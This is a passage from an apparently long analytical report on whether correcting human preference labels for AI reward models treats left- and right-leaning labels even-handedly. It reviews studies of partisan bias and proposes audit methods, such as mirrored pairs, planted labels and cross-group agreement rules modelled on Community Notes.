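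These checks make biased raters an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. The size of the gap is less certain. It fell to 1.7 when the researchers used only one of their methods for identifying users' politics, and it varied from about 1.8 on the economy to 4.5 on health. The researchers also used the random sample to count how many posts each side wrote without accounting for how many people saw them, and a widely seen post has more chances to attract a note.

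Which political side a rule affects more can depend on the fault it targets. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared posts by members of Congress. Liberals shared posts that a standard classifier rated as relatively more toxic. A rule against toxicity might therefore have affected liberals more, even if a rule against misinformation affected conservatives more. The classifier could itself be politically skewed, since the annotators who label data for such tools disagree about what is toxic.

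Unequal flags alone do not prove that a label corrector is one-sided. However, the ratios in these studies do not carry over to label correction, because the people studied chose what to publish, whereas annotators are paid to judge texts that somebody else wrote, often after passing a screening test. A preregistered test by Draws and colleagues found no effect of party on workers' errors. Many preference pairs also contain no false claim. A developer therefore could not defend flagging 2.3 times as many right-leaning labels about rent control by citing what Republicans post on X.

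### Reward models trained to prefer true statements

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* gives developers a reason to check the results of label correction even if they correct only for factual accuracy, hoping to avoid political judgments. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: science questions, claims drawn from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit falsehoods from models, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. They trained three sizes of the Pythia language model on each dataset, for 12 combinations.

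The researchers then gave the reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements on matched topics. One pair, for example, consisted of a statement that a woman should have the right to choose an abortion and a statement that abortion should be illegal. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received higher rewards on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The lean appeared even though the researchers had removed the political examples they found in the training data. They searched the data by keyword and read the matches, finding political content in about 2% of the dataset of tempting questions and in less than 1% of each of the others. A second search by GPT-3.5, on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found little.

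Fulay and colleagues also tested whether style caused the political lean. For instance, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model might learn to penalise the word. A simple model that saw only sequences of up to three words showed a similar lean when trained on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the result there. On the other three datasets, the simple model's results had no clear relationship to the main results, and the researchers leave the cause open.

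The idea that the truth leans left does not explain the results by topic well. In the paper's regression, left-leaning statements scored about 0.23 higher than right-leaning ones on labour unions but only 0.07 higher on climate change, where the scientific evidence is much clearer. Right-leaning statements scored about 0.15 higher on the death penalty and slightly higher on taxes. Most of the statements also express values, which a set of science questions cannot confirm or refute.

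The models' political lean may instead come from associations in their original training text, perhaps between the style of reference works and certain political positions. All 12 models started from the same family of base models, and Christian and colleagues' experiments suggest that another family might have behaved differently. Repeating the training with the true and false answers swapped would help identify the source of the lean. If the lean reversed, the models would have learned it from the difference between true and false statements, but if it stayed the same, the base models would be a more likely source.

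Accurately correcting factual labels could plausibly shift a reward model's preferences on questions that have no factual answer. The corrections would still be justified, because nobody should keep a false label to preserve political balance. But the developer would have to measure the shift separately, and could not treat the resulting preferences on abortion or unions as supported by the facts.

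### The argument that aligned models must lean left

Some researchers think a left lean does not need correcting. Alignment means training a model to follow chosen aims, which developers often summarise as being helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". If so, flagging more right-favouring labels than left-favouring ones might be part of aligning a model properly.

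The argument has two main premises. The first is that harmlessness, as developers practise it, means avoiding harm, discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of the left. The second is that honesty requires models to follow the best evidence, which the far right more often rejects on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff also cites research linking left-leaning people with traits such as openness and reflective thinking, and left-leaning governments with lower inequality and better public health. On this view, researchers who describe the lean as a problem are in effect arguing against alignment.

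The studies of Twitter and X give the premise about honesty some support. They suggest that, in the places and periods they covered, a truthful model would have contradicted conservative users more often, but this evidence applies only to questions with a factual answer. Hagendorff also cites Fulay and colleagues' results, and suggests that the models probably leaned left because they acknowledged the scientific consensus on issues like climate. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the experiment, because the researchers had removed the political content they found in the training data, and the lean was much larger on unions than on climate.

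The premise about harmlessness depends on who defines harm. A supporter of rent caps may be most concerned about tenants being evicted, while an opponent may be most concerned about homes not being built. On abortion, people disagree about whether the fetus is someone who can be harmed. An instruction to minimise harm leaves these questions to the people who write the guidelines and judge the labels.

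Surveys suggest that the public also disagrees about what counts as harmful content. In a survey of 3,057 people reported in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Democrats were more likely to say they would block users for false, nasty or hateful posts, and Republicans for posts they considered "woke". *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* treats preventing harm as a value that can conflict with freedom of expression. A developer who gave more weight to expression would still care about harm, but would probably flag fewer labels as harmful.

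Hagendorff concedes that harm and fairness make up a fairly narrow ethics, and that a right-wing version of alignment might also include loyalty, authority and sanctity. Current alignment work, Hagendorff says, does not consider those values. This weakens the claim that the lean arises "necessarily". If the lean results from including some values and leaving out others, a developer could choose differently. Anthropic already has to some extent, since its list of character traits includes respect for traditional values and institutions.

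The argument also largely leaves out helpfulness, which can make a model more politically even. A model can help users on both sides write equally persuasive speeches about rent caps without either speech being false or dangerous. If the lean were inevitable, models from companies with similar aims should lean to a similar degree, but OpenAI's and Google's models were far apart in the Washington Post's test.

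The research on people and governments does not help decide individual labels. A correlation between left-leaning governments and longer lives would not show which of two fair answers about rent control is better, even if the policies caused the longer lives. Some of the listed benefits, such as lower military spending, are benefits only to someone who already shares the paper's priorities.

A more modest version of the argument, that no choice of aims is politically neutral, is convincing. A developer who insists on equal results for both parties has also adopted a political standard, which can conflict with honesty. This gives developers a reason to state and defend their values, but it does not entitle them to treat an annotator who holds other values as mistaken.

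### Factual labels and value labels

Unequal correction is easiest to justify when a label depends on something a reviewer can check. If right-leaning annotators more often choose an answer that misstates the law on rent caps, the developer is justified in overturning more of their labels, provided it checks left-leaning annotators' labels in the same way.

Checkable facts can also help reviewers improve. Participants in *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) at first showed partisan bias in how they used information, but with outside feedback they learned to trust credible sources regardless of party. A developer could give reviewers similar feedback on factual labels but not on value labels, which have no answer key.

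The main danger is using a factual result to justify corrections to value labels. Suppose that, of the 500 labels on each side in the running example, 100 depend on a checkable claim and 400 on values. Suppose also that checking reveals 30 faulty labels on the right and 10 on the left. Discarding them leaves 490 left labels and 470 right ones, and the resulting reward gap of 0.04 in favour of the left is justified.

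A developer might then reason that labels from the right are three times as unreliable, and discard value labels at the same rates, 120 on the right and 40 on the left. That would reduce the totals to 450 labels from the left and 350 from the right, and the gap would grow to 0.25. About five sixths of that gap would come from assuming that people who get more facts wrong also hold less legitimate values, which none of the evidence on misinformation supports.

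Calling a value label biased requires a separate argument. Swapping the political sides of a pair could expose a double standard without the corrector having to decide who is right about rent caps. A developer may also decide that its model should never favour certain views, such as that one ethnic group deserves fewer rights, however sincerely an annotator holds them. There can be excellent moral reasons for such a rule, but the developer should record those labels as removed under a policy, because recording them as annotator bias would hide a choice that other people should be able to question.

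## How to audit a correction procedure for one-sidedness

An audit has to find out whether a corrector would have treated a label differently if the label had favoured the other political side. Flag counts alone can't show this, so the auditor also needs test labels with known faults, second opinions from people who took no part in the original decisions, and a measure of how the corrections change the trained model. A developer could run the whole sequence below, but an outsider would need the developer's records, or at least access to its reviewers or correction algorithm. Researchers have tried most of the parts separately, but none of the studies described here has combined them on political labels.

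### A log of every flag

The developer first saves each label as the annotator gave it, before anyone discards, rewrites or down-weights it. They then record every flag in a log.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label before | Answer A, for rent caps, is better |
| Label after | Discarded |
| Reason | Answer A misstates the city's law |
| Kind of reason | Factual error |
| Reviewer | R14 |
| Date and guideline version | 3 March, version 2.1 |
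| Side the label favoured | Left |

Someone who hasn't seen the flags should fill in the log's field for a label's political side, because a reviewer who has just called a label biased may be quicker to assign it one. Recording the kind of reason for each correction separates factual errors and policy removals from accusations of bias. The log should also list the labels that reviewers examined and left alone, because nobody can estimate how many faults the corrector missed without them. If the developer screens annotators before hiring them, it should keep the rejected candidates' test answers too.

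Dates help trace a skew to its source. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who proposed that stress affects annotators' preferences, suggest looking for sudden changes in labels around new guidelines, new model versions or changes in a vendor's policy. The same check works on flags. If the flag rate for right labels doubles in the week a new sample answer appears, while the rate for left labels stays the same, the auditor has reason to examine that answer. The timing alone proves little, because the mix of topics may have changed in the same week.

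An auditor could look up the flags that cite a factual error. The rest call for a test.

### Mirrored pairs and planted labels

In a mirrored-pair test, the auditor writes two versions of a review case, with the political sides swapped. In one version, an annotator prefers an answer supporting rent caps that leaves out the effect on construction, calling it "clearer". In the other, the annotator gives the same reason for preferring an answer opposing caps that leaves out the effect on current tenants. Each reviewer gets one version at random, mixed in with ordinary work, because anyone who saw both would recognise the test. An algorithm can judge both versions in separate runs. An even-handed corrector should flag the two versions equally often, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether either label is faulty.

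Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, built a test of this type for chatbots. They matched topics such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models to argue for and against each. An AI judge compared the paired answers using a list of 38 manipulation techniques. Phan and colleagues scored helpfulness separately, because a model can look balanced by hedging on everything. A label corrector can similarly look balanced by flagging nothing, since this treats every mirrored pair alike.

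To test a correction procedure for one-sidedness, an auditor can slip labels of known quality into the reviewers' queue, with equal numbers of faulty and sound labels on each political side. A faulty label might mark an answer as the more accurate of two even though it misstates a city's law. In their paper on the two meanings of bias, Fleisig and colleagues point to a similar quality check that uses items on which people could not reasonably disagree.

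Motivated labels are harder to plant because a single label rarely shows why the annotator chose it. One solution is to invent an annotator who excuses an omission in an answer supporting rent caps but penalises the equivalent omission in one opposing them, so that the double standard is visible when the two labels are compared. The auditor should report these cases separately from factual errors, since a corrector may catch false statements equally well on both sides and still be one-sided about double standards.

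The table shows the result of each measure for the one-sided corrector in the 1,000-label example and for the even-handed corrector that produced the same flag counts because the right labels contained more faults. The results depend on the assumptions that reviewers treat test items like real ones and that one in five mirrored cases is faulty.

| Measure (right / left) | One-sided corrector | Even-handed corrector |
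|---|---|---|
| Flags in the log | 120 / 60 | 120 / 60 |
| Precision | 67% / 67% | 70% / 20% |
| Mirrored cases flagged | 24% / 12% | 20% / 20% |
| Planted faulty labels flagged (recall) | 80% / 40% | 60% / 60% |
| Planted sound labels flagged | 10% / 5% | 10% / 10% |

Only the mirrored and planted tests correctly identify the one-sided corrector. Recall shows the problem most clearly, because that corrector catches planted faults that favour the right twice as often as those that favour the left.

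### How many test items the audit needs

Chance can produce a gap between the sides in a small test. A standard formula gives the number of items needed on each side to tell a flag rate of p₁ from one of p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Both values are conventional. For flag rates of 20% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, so the auditor needs about 200 items per side, or 400 in all.

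| Comparison in the example | Items per side |
|---|---|
| Recall of 80% and 40% | about 20 |
| Mirrored cases flagged at 24% and 12% | about 160 |
| Sound labels flagged at 10% and 5% | about 430 |

A small audit could therefore find the gap in recall but miss the gap in wrongly flagged sound labels. If the procedure wrongly flagged 10% of sound labels on one side and 5% on the other, an audit with 50 sound labels per side would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the difference. A report of "no significant difference" from such an audit would be weak evidence that the two rates are equal.

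The formula also assumes independent judgments, but one reviewer's verdicts tend to resemble each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the resulting loss of information with the Kish design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. In their hypothetical case, 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, are only as informative as about 48 independent ones.

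An audit could have the same problem. If ten reviewers each judged 20 right-leaning items and ten others each judged 20 left-leaning items, the same correlation would give a design effect of 2.9, and the 200 judgments on each side would carry only as much information as about 69 independent ones. Giving every reviewer items from both sides removes much of the problem, because a strict reviewer is then strict with both.

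### Blind second reviews

Planted labels may be more obvious than real faults, so the auditor also needs a sample of real labels, both flagged and unflagged. New reviewers with different politics judge them without seeing who gave each label, that person's record or the first reviewer's verdict. In their review of annotation research, Munir and colleagues warn that people who check labels made by a model become anchored to them, and a colleague's verdict could plausibly have a similar effect. Masking can't stop the new reviewers from seeing which side a label favours.

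Reviewing the unflagged labels shows how many motivated labels the procedure missed, which precision does not measure. In the example, perfect second reviewers would confirm 80 motivated labels among the flagged right labels and find another 20 among the 380 unflagged ones. On the left, they would confirm 40 and find another 60 among the 440 unflagged labels. Each side therefore has 100 motivated labels, and recall is 80% on the right and 40% on the left.

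Counts of missed faults can mislead an auditor who doesn't divide them by the total number of faults on each side. The even-handed corrector caught 60% of the motivated labels on each side, 84 of 140 on the right and 12 of 20 on the left. It missed 56 on the right and only 8 on the left, which looks like leniency towards the right but reflects the larger number of motivated labels there.

In practice, second reviewers will disagree, so the auditor should publish results separately for left-leaning and right-leaning reviewers. If both groups find lower recall on left labels, the reviewers' politics probably doesn't explain the result. If only the right-leaning group finds it, the audit has mainly measured disagreement about what counts as a fault. Asking each group to predict the other's verdicts might narrow the gap, though belief elicitation also allowed people's mistaken ideas about the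 other party to affect the labels.

### AI judges and the slants they share

Second reviews are expensive, so an auditor might use AI judges for some of them. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a carefully designed study from Princeton University. Just before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the chatbot election questions through their own accounts. They asked each question four times, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received the four answers together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory.

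In the preliminary results, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The researchers asked twice in each setting to measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A label audit should likewise submit some labels to the same judge twice.

The Princeton design cancels out a constant slant in the judges. If a judge scores every answer half a point too far towards the Republicans, the error affects answers with and without memory equally, so comparing them removes it. An auditor who compares left labels with right ones can't rely on this, because the judge's slant may differ between the two.

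The worst case is a judge that tends to miss the same labels as the corrector. In the example, the corrector caught 40 motivated left labels and missed 60. If the judge recognised all 40 but only 10 of the 60, the audit would put recall on the left at 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall on the right is also 80%, so the audit would not detect the one-sidedness.

Using judges from two companies gives limited protection against one-sidedness. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal) in role-played scenarios. Seven, including Claude, scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two judges picked from these models could easily agree because they lean the same way.

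Judges also differ in how much unevenness they call bias. Phan and colleagues therefore trained their model with one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and evaluated it with another, GPT-5.5. The ranking of models held up when they tried other judges, which supports the comparisons between models but can't rule out a slant that all the judges share. An auditor should test the judges on the mirrored pairs before using them to assess other labels, and have people from both parties check a sample of the judges' verdicts.

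### Training models under several correction rules

To learn whether the corrector's decisions matter, the developer can train reward models on the original labels, the corrected labels and randomly thinned labels, as in the comparison proposed earlier. An audit should also include labels corrected under other rules, such as using only the flags of left-leaning reviewers, only those of right-leaning reviewers, or only those that both groups accept. All the reward models should share the same base model, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from their base models.

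In the example, replacing the corrector with one of the opposite leaning would change the model's reward gap from 0.15 in favour of the left to 0.15 in favour of the right, a shift of about 0.29. The auditor still needs the planted labels to judge whether such a shift is fair.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the closest published experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected 27,375 ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and used direct preference optimisation to train seven models under five rules for handling disagreement. The rules were to keep every rating, take the majority rating, keep only unanimous items, use the first rater's judgment, or average the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did.

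Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, and the liberal version scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness. They conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than who did the rating. That is plausible, but the 53% is a relative change in one measure and the 5.0 points are a difference in another, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The prompts all concerned gender, and the experiment measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not political opinion. It shows that a rule for combining labels can change a model substantially, but not in which political direction.

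*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) measures political opinion without an AI judge. It subtracts a model's opinion alignment score with Republicans from its score with Democrats, both computed on 1,506 survey questions. If a model scores 0.80 with Democrats and 0.79 with Republicans before correction, and 0.81 and 0.76 after it, the difference has grown from 0.01 to 0.05, a shift of 0.04 towards Democrats. The auditor should also check whether the answers became more concentrated on single options, which can change alignment scores without any change of opinion.

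The paper's results by topic are a reason to test a model on more than the subjects that reviewers corrected. Models fine-tuned on left-coded material moved substantially on gun policy, family and economic inequality, whether the training data concerned the economy or music. One-sided corrections on rent control could conceivably shift a model's answers on other topics too. For reward models, comparing the scores of matched political statements, as Fulay and colleagues did, avoids converting rewards into survey answers.

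### Adapting the rater state framework

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's 2026 paper on stressed annotators includes the closest thing to a ready-made audit protocol. The audit measures the emotional style of a model's answers to 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. Software counts phrases of unconditional validation, records how early the first one appears, and compares the number of sentences that validate the user's feelings with the number that suggest help. If stressed annotators rewarded immediate comfort, these features should be strongest on the distressing prompts and close to normal on the neutral ones.

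The framework has no results yet. The paper describes a planned pilot on three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, saved after successive stages of training. Even a successful pilot would show only that the measures are reliable and can distinguish between kinds of prompt. Linking a model's style to annotators' stress would require records of the annotators' work or a controlled experiment, as the paper acknowledges.

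An auditor of political correction would have to change three parts.

| Part | Rater state framework | Political version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Distressing and neutral | Mirrored political prompts and neutral ones |
| Features | Validation, hedging, referral to help | Arguments included, caveats, willingness to help each side |
| Models compared | Successive training stages | Same stage, different correction rules |

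The rest of the framework applies well to auditing a correction procedure. Neutral prompts serve as a control, because correcting political labels should change political answers much more than answers about cooking. The framework also requires researchers to test the reliability of each measure and to decide on the analysis before collecting the data.

Developers commonly evaluate a reward model by how well it predicts human preferences held out of training. If those preferences come from the same annotators as the training data, the model scores higher for reproducing their bias. The same would be true of test labels that had passed through the same corrector as the training labels, so an audit needs test labels from outside that process.

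### Agreement across groups as a correction rule

Once an audit finds a problem, the developer needs a better rule. One candidate is to borrow the principle of Community Notes on X and accept a correction only when reviewers who usually disagree both support it. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the system's model, which predicts how user u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

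Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful and iᵤ is the user's leniency. The program uses only past ratings to infer the user's position, fᵤ, and the note's position, fₙ, on a single scale of viewpoint. When the user and the note are on the same side of the scale, the product fᵤfₙ is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint.

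The program chooses the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on μ, iᵤ and iₙ than on the viewpoint terms, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. In the published version, a note needed at least five ratings. It counted as helpful if iₙ was 0.40 or more and as unhelpful if iₙ was −0.08 or less. Anything in between needed more ratings.

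For label correction, reviewers would rate proposed corrections instead of notes. In this hypothetical example, 90% of the reviewers lean left, μ and iᵤ add up to 0.20, and the two groups are equally far from the middle of the scale.

| Reason for overturning the label | Left reviewers | Right reviewers | Plain average | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen answer misstates the law | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
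| The annotator undervalued tenants' security | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.30 |

The plain average favours the complaint about tenants. The model instead takes the midpoint between the groups, which is 0.65 for the correction about the law and 0.50 for the complaint about tenants, and subtracts 0.20. Only the correction about the law, at 0.45, passes the 0.40 threshold. This is sensible because the reason for that correction can be checked, while the reason for the complaint about tenants is a value judgment. The threshold suited the ratings on Twitter, and a developer would have to set its own.

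In a survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues compared notes chosen by this kind of model with notes chosen by simpler methods, including one that required 84% of ratings to be favourable. Democrats found the model's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful and Republicans about 10 points more. The model therefore helped most with Republicans, whom the simpler methods had served worse. A gap remained in a later survey, where nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful.

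After a first run, the program drops raters who matched fewer than 66% of the provisional outcomes, then fits the model again. This filter and a check on the notes people had written together removed about half of the raters. Filtering by agreement can remove people for dissent rather than poor work, although the standard here is cross-group agreement instead of a plain majority. A developer who copies this step should record the viewpoints of the raters it removes.

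### What agreement costs

Most proposals never reach agreement. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, examined about 1.8 million notes and found that raters had reached a verdict on 11.5% of them. Some of the others never received five ratings, which a developer could avoid by assigning reviewers to every case. But if the same share of the 180 flags in the example won agreement, the developer would correct only about 21 labels.

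Leaving the rest of the labels alone can favour one side. Doing nothing keeps the balance at 500 to 500, which is neutral if both sides have equal numbers of motivated labels. But in the version with 140 motivated labels on the right and 20 on the left, a perfect corrector would leave 360 labels on the right and 480 on the left, so doing nothing would favour the right.

Agreement can also be temporary. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on political posts were more likely to do so. Some of these disappearances may be healthy revision as more people rate a note, but others are organised. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that lost its helpful status about a day after a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote it down. Paid reviewers are harder to mobilise, but a group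 of them could still block every correction that hurt their side.

The more basic limit is that both camps can be wrong together. If left and right reviewers all rely on an outdated summary of the city's rent law, a mistaken correction gets a high iₙ, just as a true one would. Reviewers should check factual corrections against a source even when everyone agrees. The single scale of viewpoint can also miss people who disagree with both camps, such as a libertarian in a pool that divides mainly by party.

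### When the auditor leans too

A sceptic can fairly object that the audit moves the problem without solving it, since someone must write the mirrored pairs and decide which planted labels are faulty. Phan and colleagues, for example, pair Islam, as a left-coded topic, with Christianity, as a right-coded one. The model they tested gave a strong critique of Christianity but refused a blanket attack on Islam, which they count as bias. Someone could reply that the two religions hold different positions in American society, so treating the prompts equally doesn't treat their followers equally. Similarly, in the rent-control cases, a reader who thinks the evidence on construction is much stronger than the evidence on displaced tenants won't accept that the two omissions are equally serious.

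Bias in the test is harder to hide when a left-leaning team and a right-leaning team each write items and can challenge the other's. Before the audit, raters from both parties judge the strength of each version without seeing its counterpart, so that the teams can repair lopsided pairs. The auditor then reports results separately for each team's items. If both sets show lower recall for faults that favour the left, a biased test probably doesn't explain the gap. If the gap appears only on the right-leaning team's items, readers can examine those items and judge whether they are fair.

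It is better to publish results for the items both teams accept alongside results for the items they dispute. Keeping only the accepted items would be simpler, but it would drop the disputed ones, where a corrector has the most room to be one-sided. The two teams can still share assumptions, especially if both consist of educated people with a strong interest in politics.

An audit isn't neutral, because auditors have political leanings too. It can still be useful, because an auditor's lean is easier to examine than a corrector's. It is contained in a few hundred written items that opponents can inspect and rewrite, rather than spread over thousands of private decisions.

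### Publishing the evidence and protecting annotators

That reply depends on publication. X releases both the code and the ratings for Community Notes, so *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) could run the production algorithm and test alternatives. With comparable label data, outsiders could apply a different correction rule and see which labels it changed. They would need each annotator's individual labels, identified by a code instead of a name, because a file of final verdicts doesn't show who dissented.

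Published test items become less reliable over time, however, because reviewers can learn to recognise them and developers can train AI correctors on them. An auditor could publish half of the items, keep the other half for the next audit, and publish the rest afterwards.

Annotators' politics are the most sensitive part of the record. A manager who knows them could use them to decide whom to hire or dismiss, which would create the bias the audit was meant to detect. Removing names may not be enough in a small pool, because age, nationality and party together could identify someone in a team of 40. Fleisig and colleagues describe a general trade-off between collecting detailed data about annotators and protecting their privacy, and suggest collecting less data or using privacy-preserving methods.

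To keep annotators' and reviewers' politics private from their employer, an outside auditor could ask them to disclose their views voluntarily, store the answers separately, and give the developer only totals for each side. The Princeton researchers took similar precautions. They asked participants about their politics but never passed the answers to ChatGPT, and they let participants hide any part of a conversation before sharing it.

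An auditor could also try to infer reviewers' politics without asking about party. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a system that, like X's, uses only people's rating history to identify those who normally disagree. An auditor could use the same method to place reviewers on a scale. But the scale might reflect strictness or some other difference, and checking that it tracks politics would require at least some volunteers to state their politics. If it does track politics, the developer holds a political profile of every reviewer, including those who never agreed to give one.
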